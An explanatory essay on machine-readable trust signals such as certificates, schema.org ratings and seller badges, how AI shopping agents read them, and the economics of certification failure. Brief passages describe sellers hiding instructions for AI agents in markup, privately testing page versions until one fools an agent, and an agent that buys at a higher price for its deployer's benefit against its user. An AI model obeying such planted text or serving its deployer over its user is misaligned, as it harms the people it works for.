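# Machine-readable trust signals and how they get captured

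## What a machine-readable trust signal is

A trust signal is any mark that a reader takes as evidence that a party, a product or a file is reliable. Hallmarks on silver, credit ratings and the star averages beside products in online shops are all trust signals. A signal is machine-readable when software can identify it and act on it without a person looking. Browsers have read website certificates since the 1990s, and some financial regulations contain rules that depend on a bond's credit rating. AI agents, which are language models that search, compare, buy or install things for a user, now read trust signals too. They encounter many of these signals at once, usually on pages that the seller designed.

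Suppose a user asks such an agent to buy a phone charger, and the agent finds a shop page with four signals on it. The connection is encrypted, which browsers traditionally marked with a padlock. The page's code contains schema markup, structured data that a site's owner adds so that software can read the site's claims. The markup lists a rating of 4.8 stars for the charger. A "verified seller" badge from the shopping platform that handles the shop's orders appears beside the price. The product photo carries a content credential, a signed record of the file's origin and edits in the C2PA format, which is named after the industry coalition behind it. An agent could easily count all four as reasons to buy.

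### Who made each signal, who checked it and who paid

The padlock stands for a certificate issued by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that signs statements tying a cryptographic key to a web domain or a named party. If the shop used Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, the check showed only that the applicant controls the domain. It did not cover what the shop sells or whether it delivers. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the procedure. Software on the shop's server asks for a certificate, and the CA responds with a challenge, such as putting a file at a specified address on the site. The CA then looks for that file from several points on the network, so that an attacker who controls one route cannot easily fake the result. Let's Encrypt provides free certificates to more than 700 million websites, according to its *Encryption for Everybody*. Its parent body, the Internet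 Security Research Group (ISRG), is funded entirely by charitable contributions, according to ISRG's *Annual Reports*.

The agent would not have learned much more about the charger from a stricter certificate. For an "extended validation" certificate, the CA also confirms which legal entity controls the site. But the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), the industry's rules for these certificates, expressly exclude any assurance that the entity is "trustworthy, honest, or reputable in its business dealings", or even that it is actively trading.

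The seller wrote the 4.8-star rating. The markup uses *AggregateRating*, a type from the shared vocabulary schema.org, defined as an average of multiple ratings or reviews. The type also has fields for how many there were, which the seller fills in too. No one checked the rating before it went live, and typing it took a minute.

The platform made the badge and did the checking itself. Suppose it asked the seller for a company registration and a bank account at signup, and takes a commission on each sale. Then the seller pays for the badge indirectly, and the platform earns more whenever the badge brings the seller a customer.

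The seller's editing program created the photo's credential on export and signed it with a key belonging to the program's maker. A CA had earlier confirmed the maker's identity for a fee, which the maker presumably recovers from subscriptions. The credential can show that this file left that program after these edits. It can't show that the charger in the picture is the one in the box, and none of the people or companies involved so far has tested the charger.

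### Certifier, subject and reader

Every signal on the page has a certifier that vouches, a subject that the signal is about, and a reader that acts on it. For the padlock, Let's Encrypt is the certifier, the shop's domain is the subject, and the browser or the agent using it is the reader.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, calls the reader a "relying party". Its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the general rules for website certificates, define this as any natural person or legal entity that relies on a valid certificate. The definition excludes a browser maker whose software merely displays certificate information. An AI agent fits the definition awkwardly because it is neither a person nor a legal entity, yet it does much more than display information, since it may spend money based on what it reads. Under the Forum's wording, the relying party is presumably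 the user, who never saw the certificate.

An agent that reads trust signals may not be acting in the user's interest. Riedl and Desai (2025) call this the agentic loyalty problem in *AI Agents and the Law*. For example, a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer, and more accurate trust signals would not help, since the agent had already found it.

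A signal is also weak if the seller can replace the identity it is attached to. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), an economic model of markets in which software both sets prices and buys, distinguishes authenticated identities that sellers carry from place to place from identities that are easy to replace. Authenticated identities make past conduct hard to escape. If the charger seller can close one account tonight and open another tomorrow, a bad record does it little harm.

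The signals on the page differ most in who vouches. The subject vouches for itself in the markup, so the 4.8 is an advertising claim in a convenient format. The platform vouches through the badge. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which randomises platform marks to see how shopping agents respond, lists several, including "Best Seller" and "Overall Pick" labels, scarcity notices and struck-through prices. The certificate comes from an outside certifier that has no stake in whether anyone buys a charger.

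The same mark can change class, however, depending on how it reaches the reader. The 4.8 would be a platform signal if the platform computed it from its own buyers' ratings and the agent fetched it from the platform. A "verified seller" badge becomes the seller's own claim if the seller copies the image and pastes it onto a page. An agent working from a screenshot cannot tell the copy from the original, but an agent that queries the platform's servers about the seller can. The content credential belongs to more than one class, because an outside CA vouches for the software maker's name, the maker's program attests to the edits, and the seller chose what to photograph.

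### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The holder has a pair of keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. To sign a file, software first reduces it to a short number, its hash, which in practice changes if even one character of the file changes. It then uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash and attaches the signature to the file. The reader's software recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it.

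In RSA, an old scheme still in wide use, the calculation is a matter of remainders. Take a toy public key consisting of the numbers 33 and 3, and a private key of 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder of 4⁷ divided by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

A reader who knows only 33 and 3 reverses this by raising the signature to the third power:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which returns the hash, 4.

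If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the test fails, and they would need the private key to produce a signature that passes. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, 7. Real keys use the same arithmetic, with padding added to the hash, on far larger numbers. The main root key at Let's Encrypt uses a 4,096-bit number, which has more than 1,200 decimal digits, and nobody has publicly factored a number of that size.

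So far the reader knows only that the file was signed by whoever holds a certain private key, not who that is. A certificate, signed by a certificate authority (CA), ties the matching public key to an identity, such as the shop's domain. The reader then needs to know that the CA's own public key is genuine. Makers of browsers and operating systems answer this question by shipping their software with a trust list, also known as a root store, of the CAs whose signatures the software accepts. A CA at the top of the system signs its own root certificate, which proves nothing in itself, since anyone can make a certificate and sign it with their own key. The software accepts the root certificate because the software maker put it on the list.

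If the charger shop uses an RSA key, the default chain that Let's Encrypt currently publishes has four certificates. An intermediate authority named YR1 signed the shop's certificate, Root YR signed YR1's certificate, and ISRG Root X1 signed a certificate for Root YR. The last signature matters because Root YR dates from September 2025 and is not yet on the major trust lists, while Root X1 dates from 2015 and is already on them. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and uses the intermediates for everyday signing.

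The browser follows the chain upwards, checking the signature on the shop's certificate with the public key of YR1, the signature on YR1's certificate with the key of Root YR, and so on until it reaches a key on its own list. It also confirms that the domain name matches, that the certificate is within its dates, and, where it has the information, that the CA has not revoked (withdrawn) it. Expiry dates reduce the need for revocation. Under the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a website certificate issued since 15 March 2026 may last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029. But software makers may drop a root before its end date or keep accepting it afterwards. The maker of the reader's software therefore decides which certifiers count, and few users have ever looked at the list.

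Content credentials use the same mechanism, with a signed record, a certificate for the signer and a trust list separate from the browsers'. The 4.8-star rating has no signature of its own. It travels over the encrypted connection, so the certificate gives the agent good reason to believe that the number came unchanged from the shop's server, but the shop could still have made it up.

### When the reader is software

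People often misunderstand the browser padlock. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reported that only 11 per cent of participants in Google's 2021 research understood it correctly. In 2019 the FBI told the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon. Google replaced the lock with a neutral settings icon in Chrome 117, and Apple removed it from Safari 18.4. By then more than 87 per cent of connections were encrypted, and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, said the lock might be creating "a false sense of trustworthiness".

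Software doesn't need the padlock icon, because it can read the certificate, verify every signature in the chain in a fraction of a second, and search the public logs to which CAs such as Let's Encrypt submit the certificates they issue. If the charger shop advertises twenty years of trading and the logs show a first certificate from last week, an agent can notice the mismatch, though an old business may have moved to a new domain. An agent can also compare the page with thousands of others and find the same customer reviews, word for word, under six different shop names. Hardly any shopper would do this for a charger, and whether a given agent does depends on the tools and instructions its developer supplied. Language models were also trained on a great deal of old advice to look for the padlock, and may well have picked up the mistake in it.

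Sellers benefit from making their sites easy for agents to read. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) compared two versions of one shop with identical products, prices, stock and ratings. The second version added product data in structured files and markup, more explicit labels on its controls, and dated pages of evidence. Agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, all older than the strongest models of December 2026, each attempted five tasks ten times on each version. They passed 74 of 150 runs on the first version and 134 of 150 on the second. On the product comparison task, the pass rate rose from 16.7 to 93.3 per cent. Because the versions differed in several ways, the result does not show how much the evidence pages contributed. The study tested whether agents can find and use information, not whether they would catch a false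 statement. A dishonest shop could add the same files and would probably gain about as much.

A page that gets past one copy of a buying agent will probably get past most of them, because copies with the same settings apply the same policy. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, that policy might be a maximum markup over a benchmark price, or a demand for further evidence before accepting an offer. Human shoppers differ from one another, so a fake badge might fool only roughly one in twenty of them. A seller can also run the agent in private against many versions of a page and publish only the version that works. If each version independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

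Copies of an agent are less uniform than this suggests. Elnaffar and Rashidi set their models to the least random setting, yet GPT-4.1's fifty runs on the ordinary shop, ten per task, ended in 16 passes, 18 partial successes and 16 failures. If identical runs always ended the same way, each count would be a multiple of ten. A developer who learns of a trick can also change the policy for every copy at once, so repairs spread quickly.

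A reader that checks every signature perfectly is still exposed to errors and bad incentives among those who issue or seek the signals. In misissuance, a certifier grants a signal that its own rules forbid. For example, a CA might give a stranger a certificate for the charger shop's domain. In gaming, a subject fakes or buys the inputs from which an honest certifier computes the signal. The seller might pay for five-star reviews, which the platform then averages correctly. In capture, a certifier's standard comes to serve its subjects or its own revenue instead of its readers. The platform might relax the requirements for its badge because sellers with badges bring in more commission.

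## When a signal is worth believing

Buyers need trust signals because they can seldom see quality directly. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can fail without them. In the paper's example, owners of used cars know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should be sold.

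No cars sell. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth three-quarters of p to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p. Cutting the price lowers the average quality further, because the best remaining cars leave the market. If buyers could see quality and had the money, trade would create an average gain of half a unit per car. Akerlof counted such losses among the costs of dishonesty, because a dishonest seller harms both the customers it cheats and the honest sellers it drives out of business.

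Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. He said that a certifier has to be credible, and warned that large institutions of this kind can gather power "with ill consequences of their own".

### Signals that cost bad sellers more

A guarantee works partly because it is cheap for a seller whose goods rarely break. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) generalized this idea into the condition that a signal can separate good senders from bad ones only if sending it takes the good ones less money or effort.

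Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit and the other 2. Employers can see a worker's education but not their productivity. An amount y of education costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker y/2, in effort as well as money, and makes neither more productive. Employers believe that anyone with at least y* of education produces 2 and pay them 2; everyone else gets 1. A low-productivity worker who studies up to y* nets 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1, while a high-productivity worker nets 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So for any threshold between 1 and 2, only the high-productivity workers study, and the employers' belief proves correct. A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it wastes more effort and money.

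The same model can also produce a worse outcome. Suppose half the workers are of each type, employers pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education, and they assume that anyone with less produces 1. Then everyone studies, because anyone who stopped would be worse off, and employers learn nothing from the qualification. Website certificates have moved towards this outcome. Shops need one to avoid losing customers, but customers learn very little about a shop from its certificate.

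Spence used "signal" only for attributes the subject can change, and "index" for those it can't, such as age. The date of a shop's first logged certificate is close to an index because nobody can backdate the log, although a fraudster can buy an old domain.

Many badges have a flat fee. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, calls such a cost non-discriminatory because it does not depend on what the sender privately knows. If the badge brings good and bad sellers the same profit, both will pay the fee or neither will. A fee can still separate them if bad sellers lose their accounts sooner. Suppose a $200 badge adds $20 a month to a seller's profit. An honest seller who trades for five years earns an extra $1,200. A fraudulent seller whom the platform bans after six months earns an extra $120, which is less than the fee.

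### Claims that cost nothing

The seller could type 4.8 stars into the charger shop's markup as easily as any other rating. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a reader can learn from such claims when the writer knows more and wants something slightly different. They found that the writer reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the claims can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair the proof, but the theorem still holds.

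A small example shows where the ranges come from. A shop assistant knows that a product's quality is some number from 0 to 10, all equally likely. The customer wants to spend exactly that many dollars, and the assistant wants them to spend one dollar more. If the customer believed exact figures, an assistant with a product of quality 5 would quote 6, so the customer can't trust exact figures. The customer can trust a choice between two words, "basic" for quality below 3 and "good" for quality above it, and spends the average of the range, $1.50 or $6.50. At a quality of exactly 3, the assistant wants the customer to spend $4, halfway between those amounts, so the accurate word suits the assistant better at any quality above or below 3. If the assistant wanted the customer to spend at least $2.50 extra, the customer couldn't trust even a choice between two words.

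An anonymous charger shop's claims are less credible than the assistant's, because the shop wants the sale whatever the charger's quality. Every such shop will make whichever claim sells best, so the claim carries no information. Claims can be informative when lying may lead to refunds, lawsuits or a lost account. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places these claims between pure talk and verifiable evidence. Sellers inflate them, but a reader who allows for the inflation can still learn something.

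### How much a certifier reveals

Verifiable evidence works differently. Suppose a laboratory tests every charger and each seller decides whether to publish the result. Sellers with the best results publish. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the next best publish too, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unravelling, and it makes a missing certificate a bad sign. Unravelling stops short when some sellers have no result for reasons unrelated to quality, because sellers with bad results can hide among them. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) shows that a profit-maximising certifier will itself stop the unravelling short by setting a fee at which only some sellers buy a test.

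The certifier also decides what to publish. According to Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), a monopoly certifier in some markets does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the surplus. If there is nothing harmful to screen out, the label need not carry any information.

A certifier can earn more by selling its label to anyone who pays than by publishing what each product is worth. Suppose chargers are worth anything from $0 to $20, evenly spread. If anyone can buy the label and buyers assume an unlabelled charger is worthless, a labelled charger sells for the average value of $10 and an unlabelled one for nothing, so even the seller of a $1 charger will pay almost $10 for the label. If the certifier instead published each charger's exact value, its best flat fee would be $5. Sellers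 with chargers worth more than $10 would pay it, the rest would sell unlabelled at their average value of $5, and the certifier would collect an average of $2.50 per seller.

Buyers in this example lose nothing on average, but the maker of a $20 charger gets no more than the maker of a $1 one. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose the quality of their goods, certification has to reveal something or they have no reason to make them well. In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge a flat fee whatever the grade, but changing the fee may not help. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a profit-maximising certifier that charges a flat fee will give low- and high-quality producers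 the same certificates, because low-quality producers would refuse to pay that much to have their quality exposed. The certifier's profit stays the same and the market becomes less transparent.

A coarse label does not prove bad intent, however. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with its mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives exact usage. Asseyer and Weksler found that a vaguer certificate can leave a market better informed, because the certifier then sets a lower fee and more sellers take part. Energy Star covers 96 per cent of the American dishwasher market, while credit ratings, which are much finer grades, cover only about half of American municipal bonds.

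### The likelihood ratio

These models explain why a signal might carry information. To find out how much a particular badge carries, a reader needs two percentages: the share of good sellers who hold it and the share of bad sellers who do. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

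odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

If one seller in ten is bad, the odds that a seller is good are 9 to 1. If 90 per cent of good sellers and 30 per cent of bad ones hold the badge, good sellers are three times as likely to hold it, so the odds that a badge holder is good are 27 to 1. The chance that a badge holder is bad is therefore 1 in 28, or 3.6 per cent. Among 1,000 sellers, 810 good and 30 bad ones would have the badge, and 30 out of 840 is also 3.6 per cent.

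The other 160 sellers have no badge, and 70 of them are bad. Lacking the badge raises the risk from 10 to about 44 per cent, a much bigger change than having it makes. The starting odds matter just as much as the ratio. On a marketplace where half the sellers are bad, a seller with the same badge, and the same ratio of 3, still has a 25 per cent chance of being bad.

If shopping agents start skipping every seller without the badge, bad sellers have a new reason to get it. If 80 per cent of them do, the ratio falls to 90/80 = 1.125, and the odds that a badge holder is good fall to just over 10 to 1. The chance that a badge holder is bad rises to 9.0 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a seller picked at random. An agent still using the old ratio would estimate the risk at 3.6 per cent, when it is two and a half times that.

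### Goodhart's law and the cost of cheating

The flat-fee example shows why bad sellers respond this way. When the $200 badge brought in $20 a month, a seller who expected a ban after six months would have made only $120 from it, so they wouldn't buy it. If agents make the badge worth $100 a month, it would bring in $600 over the same period, so the seller buys one even if the certifier's checks haven't changed.

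This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; published 2016) models this as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may alter their features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will alter their features to gain acceptance whenever the cost is less than 2.

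Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting on that basis. Parents respond by buying books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families that really own more than 50 books, each book costs 0.04 units, and a family can spend at most 2 units, which buys 50 books. The school can then require 100 books. Only families that started with more than 50 can make up the difference, so the school sorts them correctly. The drawback is that a family with 60 books must buy 40 more. Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and its assumptions about the difficulty of gaming were partly wrong.

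Raising the standard helps only as long as meeting it costs bad subjects more than good ones, and fake reviews may well be cheaper than real ones. The certifier can also check for fakes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the game and gives the example of a rejected applicant who can earn a credential for 0.6 units, fake an income for 0.3 or fake a statement of assets for 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than being accepted. If audits catch 5 per cent of fakes, the expected cost of faking assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes them. If audits catch 40 per cent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

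By the same calculation, 20 per cent is enough to make faking pointless here. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter cheating, because audits also accuse some honest people. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks. A platform that bans sellers on thin evidence is behaving like the firm.

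### Five failures, defined by the two percentages

The table starts from the badge above and introduces one failure at a time. In the first row, every seller applies, and the certifier passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad. The figures are invented, and their sizes do not show which failures matter most.

| Failure | What changes | Good sellers showing the badge | Bad sellers showing it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a badge holder is bad |
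|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3.6% |
| Forgery | Half of the bad sellers whom the certifier refused display a badge it never granted | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 7.4% |
| Misissuance | The certifier skips its own checks and passes a seventh of the bad sellers it should refuse | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 4.7% |
| Gaming | Bad sellers fake or buy what the checks measure | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 9.0% |
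| Adverse selection | Two-thirds of good sellers never apply, and every bad one does | 30% | 30% | 1 | 10.0% |
| Capture | The certifier lowers its standard to suit sellers or its own revenue | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 9.2% |

Forgery is the only one of the five that an agent can usually defeat by asking the certifier. Forged badges don't change the certifier's own list, which still includes 30 per cent of bad sellers, so an agent that checks the list gets the ratio of 3 back. With the other four, the list itself has become unreliable or was never much use, so the agent needs evidence of how badge holders behave.

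In the adverse selection row, the certifier still passes good sellers three times as often as bad ones, but the badge is worthless because good sellers are less likely to apply. If only one good seller in six applied, the ratio would be 0.5 and the badge would be evidence against the seller, which is roughly what researchers have reported for some website seals. The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance. As Akerlof explains, when premiums rise, the people who keep buying are increasingly those who expect to need the cover.

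An attacker who breaks into a CA can commit either forgery or misissuance. Making the CA's own system sign a certificate for the charger shop's domain is misissuance, while copying the CA's private key and signing the certificate elsewhere is forgery. A browser will accept both certificates because both signatures are valid. The CA should have a record of the misissued certificate and can revoke it, but it may never learn of the forged one and has to abandon the key. Checking with a certifier protects against a forger who holds its key only if the certifier keeps a separate list of what it issued.

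When a seller gets a badge by uploading a fake company registration, it could be misissuance or gaming, depending on what the platform promised to do. If its rules require staff to look the company up in the public register and nobody did, the platform misissued the badge. If the rules require only a document, the seller gamed a weak rule.

Gaming differs from adverse selection in that the seller changes something to get the badge. A fraudster who already owns a registered company and hurries to apply is a case of adverse selection. A fraudster who sets up a company purely to qualify is gaming the badge, like the parents with their attic of books. A seller who hires more packers to meet the badge's delivery standard also changes something to get it, but buyers then receive their parcels on time. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this improvement, and a good standard is supposed to cause it.

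Adverse selection can become capture without either percentage changing. If a platform learns that its badge holders are worse than average and leaves the scheme unchanged because the fees are good, the failure has become capture. A reader would have to see the platform's internal decisions to know this. Economists often use "capture" more narrowly, to mean producers bribing a certifier, as *Opacity and honest certification* does.

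Misissuance and capture differ in whether the certifier broke its standard or changed it. An analyst who overrides the published criteria to please one client has misissued a grade. If the agency rewrites the criteria so that every such client passes, that is capture. Regulators suspected rating agencies of this after the financial crisis. The distinction is harder to apply when an agency keeps strict published criteria but overrides them every week. Under those criteria each override is a misissuance, but if the overrides consistently favour paying clients, capture is the better name, because the practice has become the standard.

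## Self-declared claims: schema markup

The charger shop can publish its 4.8 stars in a form that software can read because search engines asked websites for such data. In 2009 Google began showing "rich snippets", search results with extras such as review stars, using labels that site owners added to their pages. Each search engine had its own format for the labels, so in June 2011 Google (2011) announced schema.org, a shared vocabulary created with Bing and Yahoo. It launched with more than 100 new types, or kinds of thing that a page can describe. Google told site owners that markup could improve how their sites appeared in search results.

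### A rating in the seller's own code

Google accepts three formats for the labels and recommends JSON-LD, short for JavaScript Object Notation for Linked Data. A JSON-LD block sits in the page's code, and browsers do not display it. Leaving out an opening line that names schema.org as the vocabulary, the charger shop's block might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "65 W USB-C charger",
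  "aggregateRating": {
    "@type": "AggregateRating",
    "ratingValue": 4.8,
    "ratingCount": 212
  }
}
```

A program can extract from this that the page describes a product with an average rating of 4.8 from 212 people. Google assumes a five-point scale unless the block gives another. The seller or the seller's shop software supplied every line.

Sellers can use Google's Rich Results Test to check whether the block is well formed. An invented rating of 4.8 follows Google's format rules, but a real one typed as 4,8, as is common in much of Europe, breaks them because Google requires a dot in decimal numbers. Google's rules about honesty are among its quality guidelines, which its *General structured data guidelines* describe as "not easily testable using an automated tool".

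Schema.org started with microdata, a format in which the seller mostly labels text that shoppers can already see. JSON-LD instead repeats the claims in a separate block, so the block and the visible page can disagree.

Having schema markup is weak evidence about a seller because so many sites have it. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduced monthly counts of the domains that use each term, based on Google's crawl of the web. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reported that in the May 2026 figures, Product, Review and AggregateRating each appeared on between 1 and 10 million domains. ClaimReview, the type for fact-checks, appeared on between 1,000 and 10,000. PPC Land, a marketing news site, infers that publishing software such as WordPress generates much of the markup without any decision by the publisher.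 If good and bad shops run the same software, both will have the markup, and its likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

### How Google polices markup

Stars beside a search result can bring in customers, so shops have a reason to add them even without real reviews. Google warned in its *Rich snippets guidelines* (2012) that it might ignore misleading markup or take manual action, a penalty that follows when a human reviewer finds a violation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sends Manual Actions For Rich Snippet Spam & Spammy Structured Markup* (2014) reproduced an early notice of such a penalty, in which Google accused a site owner of tactics such as "marking up content that is invisible to users".

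Google's current rules in *Review snippet (Review, AggregateRating) structured data* still require any average rating in the markup to be visible to users on the page. A shop that shows shoppers 4.1 and gives software 4.8 breaks this rule, but an invented 4.8 in both places passes the comparison because the seller wrote both numbers. The rule does some good, since customers, rivals and regulators can challenge a number they can see. It also discourages hiding content in markup, where a seller could put instructions aimed at an AI agent. An agent can easily compare the two ratings itself. A mismatch is a bad sign, though an outdated plugin could cause one, and a match is only weak evidence that the rating is genuine.

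Google's penalty for false markup is mild. After a manual action over its structured data, a page can no longer appear with stars or other extras, but Google does not lower its ranking. A shop with no real reviews that loses its invented stars is about where it would have been without them. Judged on this penalty alone, such a shop has reason to invent stars unless detection is certain. Shops that could earn a good rating honestly have more to lose, and a shop that invents stars may also be penalised under Google's general spam policies or consumer law.

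In September 2019, Google stopped displaying stars for ratings that a business publishes about itself (Google, 2019). It called such reviews "self-serving" because the business chose to add the markup, and it included reviews that arrive through another company's widget. The limit is still in force, but it covers only the schema.org types LocalBusiness and Organization and their subtypes. The charger shop can't get stars in Google's results for itself, but it can get them for its charger, even though it has the same interest in making the sale.

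Google also tells sites not to aggregate ratings from other websites, so a seller can mark up an average from its own customers but probably not one from an independent review site. Readers who want a rating from someone other than the seller would prefer the opposite.

When Google limited self-serving markup in 2019, it told businesses that they could leave the markup in place, that Google Search would not show it, and that they would face no manual action for this alone. An AI agent that fetches the page will still find the markup in the code, with nothing to show that Google declined to use it. Markup can also remain after a manual action if the owner doesn't remove it. Google's enforcement protects people who read its search results, but not an agent that goes straight to the shop's page.

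Google's newest rule dates from 24 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google bans undisclosed incentivized reviews sites face manual action* (2026). It forbids fake reviews and reviews written in exchange for a benefit the site does not clearly disclose. Enforcement will be hard because nothing in the markup ties a review to a purchase.

### Parsed data and flat text

AI systems process schema markup in two ways. Google and Bing have parsers that extract the JSON-LD block from the page and process it separately from the text. Many AI assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software stores pages as plain text, finds the ones that best match a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Most of these systems treat the JSON-LD block like any other text. A system with a parser can record that a 4.8 rating came from the site's own markup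 and discount it. In plain text, the rating is mixed in with the rest of the page, and the model has to infer who supplied it.

In *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026) tested how much markup helps a flat-text system. They work at WordLift, which sells structured-data tools. They asked 349 questions about products, restaurants, legal topics and blog articles from four websites. They prepared each page in a version without JSON-LD, a version with it, and an "enhanced" version that spelled out the structured data in readable text, added facts from linked records and included instructions for AI agents. They tested a simple RAG system and an agent that could follow links on all three versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored their accuracy from 1 to 5. A seventh condition, which gave the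 agent an even richer page, scored 4.85, not significantly better than the enhanced version.

| Version of the page | Simple RAG system | Agent that follows links |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| HTML with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Enhanced page | 4.69 | 4.70 |

Volpini and colleagues conclude that JSON-LD alone gives "no measurable benefit" in flat-text systems, but their statistics show a small, statistically significant gain in accuracy for the simple system, with an effect size of 0.18. The gain in completeness was not significant. They put the accuracy gain at 0.17 points, although the averages in the table differ by 0.27. Either way, nearly all of it came from one site, a legal funding company, whose score rose from 3.36 to 4.20. The score for the outdoor gear site, the closest of the four to the charger shop, went from 4.92 to 4.89. Its visible pages already gave names,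 prices and descriptions, so the markup added little information.

The set-up also put JSON-LD at a disadvantage. The system indexed only about the first 20,000 characters of each page, and the block typically began around character 18,500, so indexing often cut off some or all of it. A system that parsed the block separately might have gained more. The much larger gain for the enhanced pages is open to doubt for a different reason: Volpini and colleagues took the correct answers from the same structured data that those pages spelled out. If the data had contained a false claim, an answer repeating it would have counted as accurate, so the experiment could measure how well a site's claims reach the model but not whether they were true.

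Markup helped an agent more when someone had filtered it first. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) compared two dataset-search agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One searched the open web through Google. The other searched Google Dataset Search, an index of 90 million records from pages that carry schema.org's Dataset markup. The researchers, who work at Google, gave both agents 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore", and allowed up to three results for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the pages the agents found, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

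The agent with the markup index was 65.7 per cent more precise at finding relevant, usable data. The open-web agent answered 40 per cent more of the questions, but about a fifth of its results were articles, reports and other prose, and another 8.5 per cent were portals where the user would have to search again.

Before the agents ran any queries, however, Google's classifier had discarded roughly 80 per cent of the pages with Dataset markup because the markup was invalid or misused. Some of these errors will have been honest mistakes. But false Dataset markup is presumably far less profitable than a false star rating, so there is no reason to expect unfiltered ratings to be more reliable. The precision that Chen and colleagues found is evidence for markup combined with a filter, and most agents that fetch a shop's page have no such filter.

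### Markup on pages that ChatGPT cites

Website owners increasingly want AI assistants to cite them, and schema markup is one thing they try. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) examined the 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited in answering 100 consumer health questions on 11 January 2026. Of these sources, 74.3 per cent had schema markup. It was more common on commercial health sites (86.8 per cent) than on government sites (61.3 per cent) or peer-reviewed journals (42.9 per cent).

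Jacques and colleagues looked only at pages that ChatGPT had cited, so their data can't show whether markup helps commercial sites get cited. Testing for an association requires the share of comparable uncited pages that have markup. If 86.8 per cent of uncited commercial health pages also have it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and markup is not associated with citation. If only 43.4 per cent do, the ratio is 2. Even that would not show that markup causes citation, since a publisher with staff who add markup probably also has staff who write longer pages and work on its search ranking. In the sample, 68.4 per cent of commercial pages ran past 1,500 words.

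Commercial sites also made up only 12.4 per cent of the citations, against 75.7 per cent for hospitals, government bodies, journals, encyclopedias and other established institutions. The citations were far from independent of one another. All 66 encyclopedia citations were to Wikipedia, so the 100 per cent markup score for encyclopedias reflects one website's practice.

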